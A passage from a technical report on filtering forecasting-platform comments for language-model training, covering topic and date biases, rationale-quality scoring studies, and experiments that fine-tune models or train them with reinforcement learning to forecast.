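| Law | 104 | 5% |

These figures probably understate how much Metaculus users write about technology. Many questions about AI run for years or decades, and those that have not resolved are excluded from the collection. Consistent with this, 12% of the questions that ask *when* something will happen have the AI label, compared with 7% of all questions. The table also counts questions rather than comments, and a long-running question about AI may attract far more discussion than one about a by-election. Including unresolved questions would give a model more training text about technology, but those questions have no outcomes yet.

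Manifold has no comparable published breakdown. Its users can create a market about anything, and a noticeable but unmeasured share of its markets are personal or jokes. These probably account for a smaller share of the comments than of the markets. More than half of the markets that Pei and colleagues searched had no comments, and a market about a stranger's blog is likely to be one of them. Someone with the bulk data could estimate the share of comments on each subject by having a language model sort a random sample of a few thousand comments by the subject of their market.

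The choice of subjects can mislead a model about how common dramatic events are, because people write a forecasting question about a war when they think one might happen. The members of the United Nations form more than 18,000 pairs of countries, and forecasters discuss invasions for only a handful of them. A model that learned from those threads how often one country invades another would badly overestimate the risk for the other pairs. Including ordinary news and reference works in the training data should correct some of this error, and a trainer could also test the model on pairs of countries that nobody asks about.

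Health questions create a similar problem. The pandemic coincided with a busy period on Metaculus, and health accounts for about a fifth of the labels on questions that ask for a quantity. A model might learn to expect steep exponential growth in any quantity that people are asked to forecast. On Manifold, the best-informed commenter under a market on the creator's own plans is the creator, who may also be joking or trying to move the price. A model could learn from these threads to give too much weight to commenters who sound like confident insiders, even on subjects where nobody has inside knowledge.

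### Language, country and date

Nearly all the text that researchers have studied is in English, partly because they filtered out the rest. Zong and colleagues removed non-English comments with a language-identification program but did not report how many there were. About 20% of the 400 justifications that Kotamraju and Blanco read had poor grammar or spelling or were not in English, so fewer than 20% were in another language. One of their examples, a German comment that begins "Wenn Trump", has a capital A where an "ä" should be, which may be a typing shortcut or damage from processing. A trainer who finds many such errors should check whether the download caused them before attributing them to the writers.

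No published count shows which countries the comments discuss. A trainer could make a rough one from the question titles, which on Good Judgment Open typically contain three names or dates, with places among the most common. The questions that researchers quote concern North Korea, Iran, Italy and the United States. These are too few to measure coverage, but they resemble the foreign news in an English-language newspaper. If the rest are similar, the comments would mention some countries almost only when they test missiles or face sanctions, and most of the commenters would live elsewhere. A model trained on them could then predict trouble whenever one of those countries comes up. Comments by local forecasters in other languages would help, but the language filter removes them.

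The comments also date quickly. Half the questions on Good Judgment Open stay open for 59 days or less and a quarter for 24 days or less, although the longest in the collection lasted 475. Commenters write for readers who know the current news, so they say "now", "next week" and "the new government" without explanation. The comment about a majority "now backing Draghi" was right in February 2021, but Draghi left office in October 2022. A model trained on that comment without its date could learn it as a fact about present-day Italy.

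Putting the date at the start of each record is the simplest remedy. It also lets a model learn that the right forecast depends on what people knew at the time. "Software isn't good enough yet" was a defensible opinion about Go programs in 2014 and a bad one in March 2016. With dates attached, even outdated comments are a useful record of what people expected, which later histories tend to leave out.

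Deadlines also cluster at the end of the year. In Yuan and colleagues' collection, 17% of the questions closed in December 2022, December 2023 or December 2024. People often ask whether something will happen by the end of the year. A model could learn that events tend to be decided around New Year, or treat 31 December as the deadline when a question gives another date. Rewriting some questions with different deadlines would not work, because the comments and forecasts apply only to the original dates. It is safer to limit the number of year-end questions in the collection.

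### Questions that resolve "no"

Most yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve "no". Yuan and colleagues don't report the share, but their test results put limits on it. GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, answered 67% of 401 questions correctly and had an F1 score of 0.32. The F1 score measures how well a model finds the "yes" cases:

$$F_1 = \frac{2Y}{2Y + E}$$

Here $Y$ is the share of all questions on which the model correctly answered "yes", and $E$ is the share it got wrong. With $E$ at 0.33, $Y$ is about 0.08. The other correct answers, about 59% of all questions, were "no", so at least that many questions resolved "no". The same calculation for BLOOM-560M, a small model, shows that at least 19% resolved "yes". Between about 59% and 81% of questions therefore resolved "no", assuming the researchers calculated F1 for "yes" answers, as is usual.

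A model can use this to score better without understanding the questions. If 35% of questions resolve "yes", answering 35% every time gives a Brier score of about 0.23, slightly better than always answering 50%. The improvement would come from question writers' tendency to ask whether something new will happen, since most new things don't happen by the deadline. But if the question is whether a government will still be in office in July, "yes" is the answer that means nothing has changed. A model that had learned to favor the word "no", rather than to expect little change, would get such questions wrong.

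The wording of the comments makes the two lessons hard to separate. Half of the justifications on Good Judgment Open contain at least one negation, such as "no" or "not", and a quarter contain three or more. This surprised Kotamraju and Blanco, because the questions contain none. But arguments against change often list things that have not happened: no leader has visited, nobody has scheduled a vote, the talks have not resumed. Negations, low probabilities and "no" outcomes will therefore often appear together, and a model could learn to lower its forecast whenever a comment contains "not". That would be a mistake with a comment such as "the government has not lost a vote", which is a reason to think that the government will survive.

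A trainer can break this link by reversing some questions. "Will Kim visit Seoul before 1 October?" becomes "Will Kim stay away from Seoul until 1 October?", the forecast changes from 5% to 95%, and the outcome changes from "no" to "yes". The comment about North Korean leaders needs no editing because it supports both versions. Reversing half the yes-or-no questions at random would make "yes" and "no" about equally common. The trainer would need to leave out comments such as "I'm at 5%" or "still a no for me". A language model would also have to check that each reversed question still matches the original criteria.

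## Telling well-reasoned comments from poor ones

Many comments remain after a trainer removes the stock phrases, the near-copies and the comments that give away the result, and their quality varies widely. Researchers have tried to sort such text automatically since at least 2017, first by counting words and more recently by having a language model read each rationale. The methods have improved considerably, but even the best is better at finding bad rationales than at ranking good ones.

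### Early clues in the wording

Zong and colleagues ranked 2,284 Good Judgment Open users by Brier score, adjusted for question difficulty, and compared the writing of the best 500 with that of the worst 500. The best forecasters wrote longer justifications, averaging 69 tokens against 47. Their language was less emotional, contained more numbers, and focused more on the past and less on the present and future. They also hedged more. The phrase "it seems unlikely" was typical of good forecasters, while "it will be" was typical of bad ones.

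The researchers then trained programs to tell good forecasters from bad ones by their text alone. BERT, an early language model, separated the best 200 forecasters from the worst 200 with 77% accuracy, and the best 1,000 from the worst 1,000 with 65% accuracy. Guessing would give 50%. The lower figure is more relevant to someone training a model, who has to judge the many middling forecasters too. A much simpler program that only counted words and pairs of words was never more than five percentage points behind BERT, so most of the signal came from word choice.

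Even one justification gave some information about a forecaster's skill. When BERT ranked people by the first text they had posted, 67 of its top 100 were in the better half of forecasters. Ranking people by the score of their first forecast put 62 from that half in the top 100, and that score isn't available until the question resolves.

Hedging is a less reliable sign than it first seemed. Zong and colleagues also compared accurate and inaccurate earnings forecasts by the same analyst, for 19 financial analysts, and found less hedging in the accurate ones. Perhaps skilled people hedge more in general, but any one person is right more often when they feel sure. If so, filtering for hedged comments would select good authors but not their best comments.

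Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, checked the finding in two tournaments. Use of tentative words such as "maybe" correlated with accuracy at .17 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) among 485 paid forecasters in 2019, but at only .03 in the older intelligence tournament.

Comparison classes were a more consistent sign. A comparison class is a group of similar past cases from which a forecaster can take a base rate. The researchers chose two rationales for each of 100 questions, one with a comparison class and one without. They then trained a random forest, a method that combines the outputs of many decision trees, to tell the two kinds apart. It relied on words such as "year", "average" and "between". Its scores correlated with accuracy at .18 in the 2019 tournament and .32 in the older one.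 Weighing opposing considerations correlated with accuracy about as strongly, at .20 and .28.

In the last season of the older tournament, forecasters also ticked a box to say whether they had used a comparison class. Their answers had a correlation of only .15 with accuracy, compared with .33 for the program's scores for their written rationales. Part of the program's advantage may come from length, since longer rationales scored much higher on comparison classes, but length alone predicted accuracy less well.

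Kotamraju and Blanco tested whether the text could improve the crowd's answer. For every day that a question was open, their program predicted "yes" or "no" from forecasts made in the previous ten days. Adding up the probabilities gave the right answer 77.97% of the time. A neural network that used only the numbers reached 78.81%, and one that also used the text of the question and the justifications reached 81.27%, so about three quarters of the improvement came from the text. In the last quarter of the time a question was open, when the news has usually settled most of the matter and the crowd knows it, the network that used text did worse than the simple sum, at 84.67% against 88.22%.

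The whole gain came from the hardest quarter of the questions, where accuracy rose from 29% to 64%, while accuracy fell on the other three quarters. That rise overstates the improvement, because Kotamraju and Blanco defined hard questions as those the simple methods got wrong, and tossing a coin would have scored 50% on them. The test also covered only 88 questions, and the many days counted for each question share one outcome, so the overall gain of three points is encouraging but tentative.

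Their reading of 400 justifications is easier to apply. Half came with correct predictions and half with wrong ones.

| Feature of the justification | Wrong predictions | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 tokens | 78% | 65% |
| Refers to an earlier forecast | 31.5% | 16% |
| No logical argument | 62.5% | 47.5% |
| Poor grammar or spelling, or not English | 24.5% | 14.5% |
| Generic argument | 16% | 14.5% |

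Keeping only the justifications that contain a logical argument would raise the share of correct predictions in this sample from 50% to 58% but discard more than half of the text.

### Sixty patterns and one score

In June 2026 Karvetski and colleagues, a largely different team from that of 2022, replaced the word counts with a language model. They wrote plain-English descriptions of sixty reasoning patterns, or *Explanation Quality Markers* (EQMs), and for most of them predicted whether the pattern would be associated with better or worse accuracy. GPT-4o then scored each of the 55,463 filtered tournament rationales on every pattern, giving 0 for no evidence of it, 1 for some evidence and 2 for clear evidence. For example, "simplification bias" means reducing a complicated situation to a simple one, and "timing" means taking into account how long the question has left to run.

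Sixty scores are hard to use as a filter, so the researchers combined them into one with a method called LASSO. It chooses a weight $b$ for each pattern so as to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$\text{average of } (a - b_0 - b_1 s_1 - b_2 s_2 - \dots)^2 \; + \; \lambda \, (|b_1| + |b_2| + \dots)$$

Here $a$ is the accuracy of a forecast and each $s$ is the rationale's score on one pattern. The first part measures how badly the weighted scores predict accuracy. The second part adds a penalty for every nonzero weight, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If a pattern improves the prediction too little to offset the penalty, its weight becomes exactly zero. The researchers first dropped ten patterns that appeared in fewer than 1% of rationales. Of the remaining fifty, 19 kept a nonzero weight for predicting the accuracy of single forecasts, and 20 did for predicting the accuracy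 of forecasters over a season.

A method with this many weights can fit chance patterns in the data. To prevent that, the team split the questions into five groups, fitted the weights on four of them and scored the rationales in the fifth, then repeated this until they had scored every group. For the analysis of forecasters, they split the people the same way.

The composite had a correlation of .19 with the accuracy of single forecasts, measured as the difference between the forecast's score and the crowd's. A composite built the same way from 122 older text measures, including the 2022 comparison-class program, had a correlation of only .06. For forecasters who had written on at least ten questions in a season, the correlations were .51 for the first composite and .39 for the one built from older measures.

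The correlation of .19 is low partly because luck limits how high it can be. In the earlier example, the commenter is at 10% and the crowd is at 25%. If each is equally likely to be right, a judge who always knew which of them was right would still have a correlation of only about .20 with the score difference, because the event itself is so unpredictable. Real disagreements are often larger, which raises the limit, but no reader of rationales could get close to 1. Averaging over a season removes much of the luck, which is why the figures for forecasters are so much higher.

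The table shows the largest weights. GPT-4o's scores were put on a common scale first, so the weights within a column are comparable.

| | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Better accuracy | Text and probability agree (+0.023); calls the outcome inevitable or impossible (+0.011) | Text and probability agree (+0.046); timing (+0.032); agrees with a teammate (+0.025) |
| Worse accuracy | Extreme confidence (−0.019); confirmation bias (−0.010) | Simplification bias (−0.036); text and probability disagree (−0.031); looks only at the case at hand (−0.027) |

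The most useful sign of a well-reasoned comment is whether its probability matches its words. Someone who writes that a deal is "possible but far from certain" and enters 95% has made a mistake that anyone can spot without knowing about the deal. Many comments on Metaculus and Manifold give no probability, so this check can't be applied to them. To score those comments, a trainer would have to fit new weights without it and should expect the score to be less reliable.

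The composite counts "inevitable or impossible" in a rationale's favor but "extreme confidence" against it, which seems odd. Each weight shows what a pattern adds once the others are included, so the pair may separate "this can't happen, because parliament doesn't sit until May" from certainty without a reason. Another possible explanation is that most forecasting questions resolve "no" and people call things impossible more often than inevitable, so the composite could partly reward arguing that nothing will happen. A trainer can test for this by calculating the correlation separately for forecasts above and below the crowd's.

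Statistical reasoning, the habit that forecasting courses recommend most, has a weight of only 0.001 in both formulas. This doesn't mean it is useless. In the formula for forecasters, people who never look beyond the case at hand already lose points, so giving points to those who do adds little. The reason for the low weight is less clear in the formula for single forecasts, which has no such penalty.

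### Does the score hold up elsewhere?

The tournament questions resolved between 2011 and 2015, and GPT-4o was trained on text written long afterward. It may have scored some rationales lower because its training data included the outcomes, which would be leakage in the scorer. To check for this, Karvetski and colleagues applied the same weights to 42,809 rationales from a separate study whose questions resolved in summer 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. The correlations fell only slightly, to .16 for single forecasts and .46 for forecasters, even though the participants were different and forecast quantities instead of yes-or-no events. The study had only 24 questions, so it is a better test of whether the score works for new people than of whether it works across topics.

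Scoring old threads with a newer model brings back the risk of judging comments by outcome instead of reasoning, because a 2026 model's training data covers the outcomes of nearly everything people discussed on these sites before this year. Trainers can check the weights most safely on questions that resolved after the scoring model was trained.

Changing the scoring model made little difference to the results. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores gave correlations of .15 and .54, and averaging the two models' scores gave .19 and .55. The models agreed 82% of the time on whether a pattern was present at all.

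How GPT-4o was prompted mattered more. When asked about one pattern at a time, it reported clear evidence that the text and the probability disagreed in 497 of 500 rationales. It didn't do this when given the whole list, which included the opposite pattern. Anyone who trims the list to save money should therefore compare the new scores with the old on a few hundred rationales.

There is little money to save on scoring. GPT-4o scored all 55,463 rationales for about $400. The working estimates for the three platforms and the tournament imply about 1.4 million comments, excluding stock phrases. Scoring them all at the same price would cost around $10,000, which is very little next to the cost of training a large model. A trainer could reduce it further by skipping the shortest comments.

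### Why weak rationales are easier to find

Karvetski and colleagues' composite score separates the worst rationales from the rest but distinguishes little among the others. They sorted the rationales by score into nine groups of equal size. Forecasts in the lowest group were on average 0.13 worse than the crowd, and those in the third-lowest group were 0.04 worse. After that, accuracy changed little, improving by 0.01 across the middle three groups and by 0.02 across the top three.

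Bad rationales often have faults that a reader can see in the text, such as a number that contradicts the words or a sweeping claim with no support. Two competent rationales are harder to tell apart, because the difference may be in facts that neither mentions, or in how well each author turned the evidence into a number. People also leave out much of what they know, so a regional specialist's one dull sentence may draw on ten years of reading.

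For forecasters the picture is a little better. Average accuracy kept rising through the middle and top groups, though most steeply at the bottom.

Another of the team's experiments supports the same conclusion. They took the first thirty forecasts on each question and kept only the ten or twenty with the best rationales. This did little to improve the median forecast, because most of the wild guesses that the filter removes barely affect a median anyway. Choosing people with good average text scores or good records worked better.

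The asymmetry suggests filtering a training set by removing the lowest-ranked rationales. Dropping the lowest ninth of the tournament rationales would remove 11% of the texts and improve the average score difference from about −0.045 to −0.034. Keeping only the highest ninth would remove 89% of the texts, and those left would be only slightly more accurate than the ones in the middle. Forecasting text is too scarce to discard that much for such a small gain.

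### What human readers reward

In the tournament's last season, some forecasters rated other people's rationales on a five-point scale for how well the writer had followed the tournament's own checklist for good forecasting. Karvetski and colleagues had 58,104 of these ratings, on 5,190 rationales. Although the raters had forecast the same questions themselves, their average ratings had a correlation of only .07 with the accuracy of the writers' forecasts.

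| Correlation with accuracy | Text score | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament, single forecasts | .23 | .07 |
| Tournament, forecasters | .50 | .40 |
| 2025 study, single forecasts | .16 | .19 |
| 2025 study, forecasters | .46 | .33 |

Random disagreement among the raters doesn't explain this. Two raters typically had a correlation of only .33 with each other, but each rationale had about 11 ratings. By the standard formula, an average of 11 such ratings has a reliability of about .84, where 1 means no random error. The raters shared a standard, but it wasn't closely tied to accuracy.

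Length made up much of the raters' standard. The square root of the word count had a correlation of .62 with the average rating, but its correlation with accuracy in the same sample was slightly below zero. Raters also gave great weight to facts, which were associated with accuracy, but less strongly than the raters assumed. Extreme confidence hardly affected the ratings, although it was the strongest sign of inaccuracy once the other patterns were taken into account.

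The comparison is slightly unfair to the raters, who saw the rationale without the probability. They therefore couldn't use the sign that helped GPT-4o most, a mismatch between the two. The gap for forecasters is also less certain than the gap for single forecasts, because it is based on 141 people and could be due to chance.

In the 2025 study, the human readers did slightly better than the text score on single forecasts, though they too liked long rationales (a correlation of .53). Two differences in the study's design could explain this. First, the readers rated how helpful a rationale was for revising their own forecast, which may be a better question than whether it followed a checklist. Second, participants had to write about every question they were given, so a short answer may be a sign of rushing, whereas a tournament volunteer who writes one line may have nothing to add. The data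 are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Votes and prizes

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of upvotes with accuracy on any of the three platforms. The tournament's ratings are the nearest evidence, but they probably make upvotes look more reliable than they are. The raters judged the comments they were shown against a checklist, whereas voters choose what to read and may vote for a joke or for a conclusion they already hold. Early comments also have more time to collect votes than late ones. Some people vote after the result is known, so a vote count downloaded later can reflect hindsight. A trainer could avoid this only by saving the counts while the question is open.

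Comment prizes have more careful judges. In its Metaculus Cup series, Metaculus set aside $1,500 of a $5,000 prize pool for the ten best comments, with $300 for the winner. It looks for clear reasoning and useful information, and tells entrants that a comment can win even if its prediction was in the wrong direction. This rule sensibly stops the judges from rewarding luck, but it also leaves them with only their impression of the text, which is what misled the tournament's raters.

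The field of serious competitors for comment prizes is also small. The page for Metaculus' *Will a participant reach the $750 comment prize cap*, a forecasting question about the summer 2025 cup, lists the presence of four or five such competitors as a factor. In *Winners of the Forecast With GiveWell Series*, about a contest with the charity evaluator GiveWell, five people shared all the comment prizes and one of them reached the $1,500 limit. Ten winning comments per tournament would be too few for a training set, and a few regulars would write most of them.

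The most accurate forecaster and the writer of the best rationale can also be different people. RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* describes a small tournament in which one person had the best accuracy from May to September and another wrote the best rationale in September. This is a single case, but it is what one would expect from the ratings.

Prizes may matter more for what they encourage people to write. In an experiment in the 2022 study by Karvetski and colleagues, forecasters who knew that graders would judge how well their rationales followed the checklist wrote about 21 more words per rationale. Their accuracy improved by 0.04 on a standardized scale, compared with 0.18 for people who worked in teams. A sponsor who pays for good comments should expect longer ones, with a small gain in accuracy at best. That may still be worth the money to someone training a model who wants more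 explanation from each forecaster.

### One comment, four filters

A trainer could choose comments by the forecast's outcome, the author's record, votes or a score computed from the text. In the tournament data, an author's accuracy in one season was the best predictor of their accuracy in the next, with a correlation of .70 against .55 for the text score. For the accuracy of a single forecast, the text score was the slightly better predictor, with a correlation of .16 against .13 for the author's past accuracy. The text score is therefore slightly more useful than the author's record for choosing individual comments.

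An invented example shows how differently the four filters behave. Suppose a question asks whether dockworkers at a certain port will strike before 1 March. On 20 January the crowd forecast is 30%, and a user enters 12% with this comment:

> The union has threatened to strike in all nine pay rounds since 2008 and walked out once. The two sides are 1% apart and still meeting. A strike needs 14 days' notice, so talks would have to collapse within four weeks. I'd go above 30% if members reject the offer on 5 February.

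Members do reject the offer, and the dockworkers strike on 20 February.

The outcome filter discards the comment because its score difference is 0.70² − 0.88², or about −0.28. It keeps the comment of another user, who entered 60% because "unions always strike in winter" and scored +0.33. If the first user's 12% was right, the filter would discard that user's comment in 12% of cases even though its reasoning was not at fault. It would also discard every other comment on the page that leaned toward "no", so the surviving comments would make the strike look more predictable than it was.

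We can't clearly tell from a commenter's record whether a comment is well reasoned. Suppose this user forecast 12 earlier questions and beat the crowd by 0.02 on average. If luck moves a single score difference by about 0.09, as in the earlier example, the average of 12 is uncertain by about 0.026, which is more than the advantage. Most commenters have a record this inconclusive or none at all. A strict cutoff on track record would keep mainly comments from the prolific few, whose habits are already overrepresented, and it would keep their careless comments as well as their good ones.

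The comment also has few votes. It has three, while a 500-word history of the union that contains no forecast has fourteen. Any vote cutoff between those numbers would keep the history and remove the comment's argument.

The text score would very probably keep this comment. The probability fits the words, since one strike in nine rounds is 11%. The user considers the time left and doesn't claim certainty. The promise to update on 5 February is good practice, but the formula doesn't count it.

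| Filter | What it needs | Verdict on the example | Usual mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | A resolution and the author's forecast | Drop | Keeps lucky guesses |
| Author's record | Dozens of earlier questions | Unclear | Loses newcomers |
| Votes | Enough readers | Drop | Favors length |
| Text score | The question, the comment and ideally a probability | Keep | Keeps well-presented errors |

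Filtering by both the text score and the author's record helps somewhat. If the two were unrelated, together they would correlate at about .21 with the accuracy of single forecasts, but they probably overlap, which would lower the correlation. It would be reasonable to remove the comments with the lowest text scores first, then use long records, where they exist, to decide how often to repeat an author's comments in the training data.

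### Good reasoning and the look of it

If the user had the history wrong and the union had walked out in four of the nine pay rounds, the base rate would be 44% and the forecast of 12% would be far too low. The comment would still get the same text score, because GPT-4o judged the rationales without looking anything up. The most serious objection to text scores is that they may select comments that only look well reasoned.

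In the 2026 study, Karvetski and colleagues found that newcomers randomly assigned to forecasting training scored higher than untrained newcomers on five patterns, including the use of facts, but the two groups were almost equally accurate over three seasons. This supports the objection, because it shows that people can learn to write in the approved way without forecasting noticeably better. But the groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit, and the larger 2022 analysis found one.

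However, the score predicted accuracy among people it had never been fitted to. Unlike the human raters, it did not favor long rationales, as it would have if it rewarded only polish. It also captures some real errors, not just style, such as a probability that contradicts its own explanation.

The writers in both datasets had no reason to aim for a high score, so the score is fairly safe to use on old comments by people but much less safe on anything written by bots. The Metaculus bot template includes instructions to produce several of these patterns, so its output will tend to score well whether or not the forecast is any good. A trainer should remove bot comments before scoring, or the filter may select them over human ones. Human comments would eventually have the same problem if a platform awarded prizes by text score and commenters learned which patterns raise it.

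A trainer can test how much a score depends on a comment's appearance by deliberately adding errors to some good comments. If "walked out once" becomes "walked out four times" and the 12% forecast stays the same, a useful scorer should give the comment a lower score, because the forecast no longer fits the history. If the history and the forecast change together, so that the comment is consistent but false, the score will probably stay the same. Only a fact check can catch that second kind of error. A language model could do the check by searching sources published before the comment's date, and it would only need to check comments that pass the first filter.

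Luck makes one outcome a poor guide to the quality of one comment, but it largely cancels out over several hundred resolved questions. Outcomes are therefore useful for testing a filter, though not for choosing comments. The forecasts in the comments a filter keeps should be more accurate, relative to the crowd's, than those in the comments it rejects. If they aren't, the filter is selecting for style, and the trainer would do better to use the unfiltered threads.

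## What training on forecasting text has been shown to do

Nobody seems to have published a study that uses human comments from Metaculus, Good Judgment Open or Manifold to train a language model to write. The closest work is a program that Kotamraju and Blanco built to improve on the crowd forecast, which used comments as evidence but couldn't write comments itself.

The case for training on comments therefore rests on related experiments. People hope that this training will make a model's forecasts more accurate, its stated confidence better calibrated (including about settled facts), or its reasoning more honest in general, for instance by admitting that the evidence for a medical treatment is mixed. A model could improve in any one of these ways without improving in the other two.

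### Training on a model's own rationales

*Fine-tuning* means training a finished model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wanted to fine-tune a model on good rationales, but most human forecasts come with little or no reasoning. So they had GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 write the rationales. They varied the prompt and the news articles to get 16 candidates at a time.

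They kept a rationale only if its forecast had a better Brier score than the crowd's and was within 15 percentage points of it. They then averaged the model's forecast with the crowd's and used the result in the training example. If the crowd is at 30% and the event does not happen, a rationale that ends in 20% qualifies, and the training example uses 25%. A rationale that ends in 10% scores even better but is excluded because it is too far from the crowd. The same limit would have removed the lucky 60% forecast in the dockworkers example.

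These precautions are meant to prevent overconfidence. Suppose the crowd's 30% is exactly right, and the candidate rationales are split equally between forecasts of 20% and 40%. The 20% rationales are kept when the event does not happen, which is 70% of the time, and the 40% rationales are kept the other 30%. The kept forecasts average 26%, so a model trained on them would learn to forecast below the true chance, even though the candidates averaged 30%. Averaging with the crowd halves the error, giving 28%.

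Of 73,632 rationales, 13,253 passed screening, and the budget allowed fine-tuning GPT-4 on only the newest 6,000. On 914 later questions, the full system scored 0.179 (lower is better), compared with 0.186 without fine-tuning and 0.149 for the crowd. Without fine-tuning or news articles, it scored 0.206, so the articles improved the score nearly three times as much as fine-tuning did. Some of the full system's 0.007 gain over the version without fine-tuning came from averaging two different models, since the fine-tuned model alone scored 0.182.

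A trainer could apply the same filter to human comments when the commenter's forecast is known. But the generated rationales have an advantage, because GPT-4 and Claude wrote them from articles that were also in the training input. The fine-tuned model therefore received the evidence before the argument. A human comment often relies on something the commenter read elsewhere, so fine-tuning on many such comments could teach a model to make up convincing facts.

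*LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) adds a control that Halawi and colleagues lacked. The researchers trained Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, on its own reasoning, ranked by how close each forecast came to the outcome. They trained a second copy on the same reasoning with the outcomes randomized. Phi-4 scored 0.221 before training, 0.214 after training with randomized outcomes and 0.200 after training with the real ones (lower is better). A third of the improvement therefore appeared even without true outcomes.

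The properly trained model also put 36% of its forecasts below 5%, up from 21%. If most of the test questions resolved "no", as they usually do, some of the remaining gain may come from the model leaning toward "no" in general.

### Training on outcomes alone

Reinforcement learning trains a model without example answers. The model writes several rationales for the same question, each ending in a probability. The outcome determines the reward for each, so no human has to write or grade a rationale. Suppose an event does not happen, and four attempts end in 10%, 20%, 40% and 50%. If the reward is one minus the Brier score, the rewards are 0.99, 0.96, 0.84 and 0.75, an average of 0.885. Training makes the text of the two above-average attempts more likely and the text of the other two less likely.

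In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on prediction-market questions. The model matched the accuracy of o1, then a leading OpenAI model, with about half the calibration error.

The choice of reward affects training. *Future-as-Label* (2026) used the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, and limited forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9% because giving 0% to something that then happens would earn an infinitely bad score. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, written with the forecasting company Mantic in March 2026, reports steadier training with the Brier score, which stays between zero and one.

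Mantic trained gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, on about 10,000 questions written by software. On a Metaculus test where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, marginally above Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Answering 18.8% to every question, the share of "yes" outcomes in the previous tournament, would have scored 22.3, almost half of the trained model's score. Without Mantic's prepared research and forecasting tools, the gain from training was 3 points instead of 7.

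In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let a model run its own searches while training on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions. The model learned to search less, going from 3.8 searches per question to 2.25, and its Brier score was slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's (0.254 against 0.256, where lower is better). But a constant answer of 50% would have scored 0.250 and beaten both. The questions were hard because the researchers kept only those with a market price between 10% and 90%, but the market scored 0.189 on them.

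Because resolved questions are scarce, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated them from news articles in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*. A language model wrote up to three questions for each of about 248,000 articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by 17 July 2025. A second model removed questions that the article didn't clearly answer, picked the best one from each article and rewrote passages that gave the answer away. This left 52,183 of the original 745,000 questions. The training set cost about $2,200, or four cents a question.

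Lucky guesses are rarer than on yes-or-no questions because the answers are names and places. The team rewarded the model for both correct answers and well-judged probabilities. With the probability reward alone, the model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time, which avoids error but gives no forecast. With both rewards, it did so about 4% of the time. On the team's test, the trained model, which has 8 billion parameters, had a better Brier score than an OpenAI model fifteen times its size.

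### Whether accuracy still needs human comments

Human comments now look unnecessary if the only goal is accurate forecasts. This judgment draws on separate studies, because nobody has directly compared training with and without human comments.

The platforms' questions are still useful without the comments underneath. Chandak and colleagues trained one version of their model on 20,000 Manifold markets, another on 20,000 news questions and a third on half of each. The Manifold version improved on yes-or-no questions from Metaculus but barely improved on open-ended questions, while the news version did the opposite. The mixture was the best compromise, so the final model also trained on 2,000 resolved Metaculus questions.

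Crowd forecasts are another possible training signal. The thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) uses market prices as a stand-in for the true probability. If an event has a 10% chance, a single outcome, recorded as 0 or 1, is off by 0.1 or 0.9, while a market price of 15% is off by only 0.05. But training a model to match the market doesn't reward it for being more accurate than the market.

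Human rationales might still help as a warm-up before reinforcement learning. Chandak and colleagues tested a warm-up with 10,000 rationales from xAI's Grok 3 Mini. The final model was more accurate and better calibrated, but its overall score was slightly worse. The rationales cost $15, a price human writers would struggle to match.

The best argument for human comments is that an outcome reward doesn't depend on how a model reached its number. Afifi and colleagues print a transcript in which their trained model had to forecast, as of 11 June 2026, whether Donald Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by the end of the month. The model searched for Trump's positions in the 2024 campaign and listed as an uncertainty whether he would change course if elected. Any regular on Metaculus would have pointed out that the election was over. The model answered 20% and no meeting took place,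 so the forecast received a penalty of only 0.04. In training, it would have received a reward of 0.96.

Outcome training can still produce more orderly reasoning. *Forecasting Supply Chain Disruptions with Foresight Learning* (2026) reports that a model's score for using an explicit forecasting method rose from 0.25 to 0.96 after training. The model also started from base rates more often, although nobody had prompted it to. So a model can develop even the habits that make comments attractive as training text without training on comments. But more orderly reasoning doesn't guarantee that the stated base rates are true or that they influence the forecast.

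### How accurate AI forecasters have become

The leading AI systems now forecast about as well as professional forecasters. In early 2024, Halawi and colleagues' system was clearly less accurate than the crowd. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, tested models on 464 Metaculus questions and concluded that the best could match the average person on a forecasting site but not experts. In Metaculus's contest between professionals and bots, the professionals led by about 20 points per question in spring 2025, but that lead had almost disappeared by summer 2026.

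Most of this progress came from better general models and better research tools. Mantic's system beat the Metaculus crowd and most professionals in the fall 2025 cup with no forecasting-specific training. General models were presumably pretrained on some public forecasting threads, but nobody has measured what those threads contributed.

Less specialized systems still do worse than the markets. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026) replays old prediction-market events for AI agents, showing them only information available at the time. Research tools helped all 12 models tested, but none did as well as the market.

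### Telling a model to use base rates

Instead of training a model to use base rates, one could ask for them in the prompt. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested dozens of prompts, including one that asks the model to list and rate reasons for "no" and for "yes", then check itself for overconfidence and consider the base rate. Most prompts made almost no difference. Mentioning base rates helped slightly, but telling models to reason in a Bayesian way, by formally updating a starting probability, made their forecasts worse.

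Halawi and colleagues found something similar. GPT-4 scored 0.208 when given only the question and 0.209 when also given detailed instructions for reasoning (lower is better). A smaller model, Llama 2 13B, did considerably worse with the instructions, scoring 0.268 instead of 0.226.

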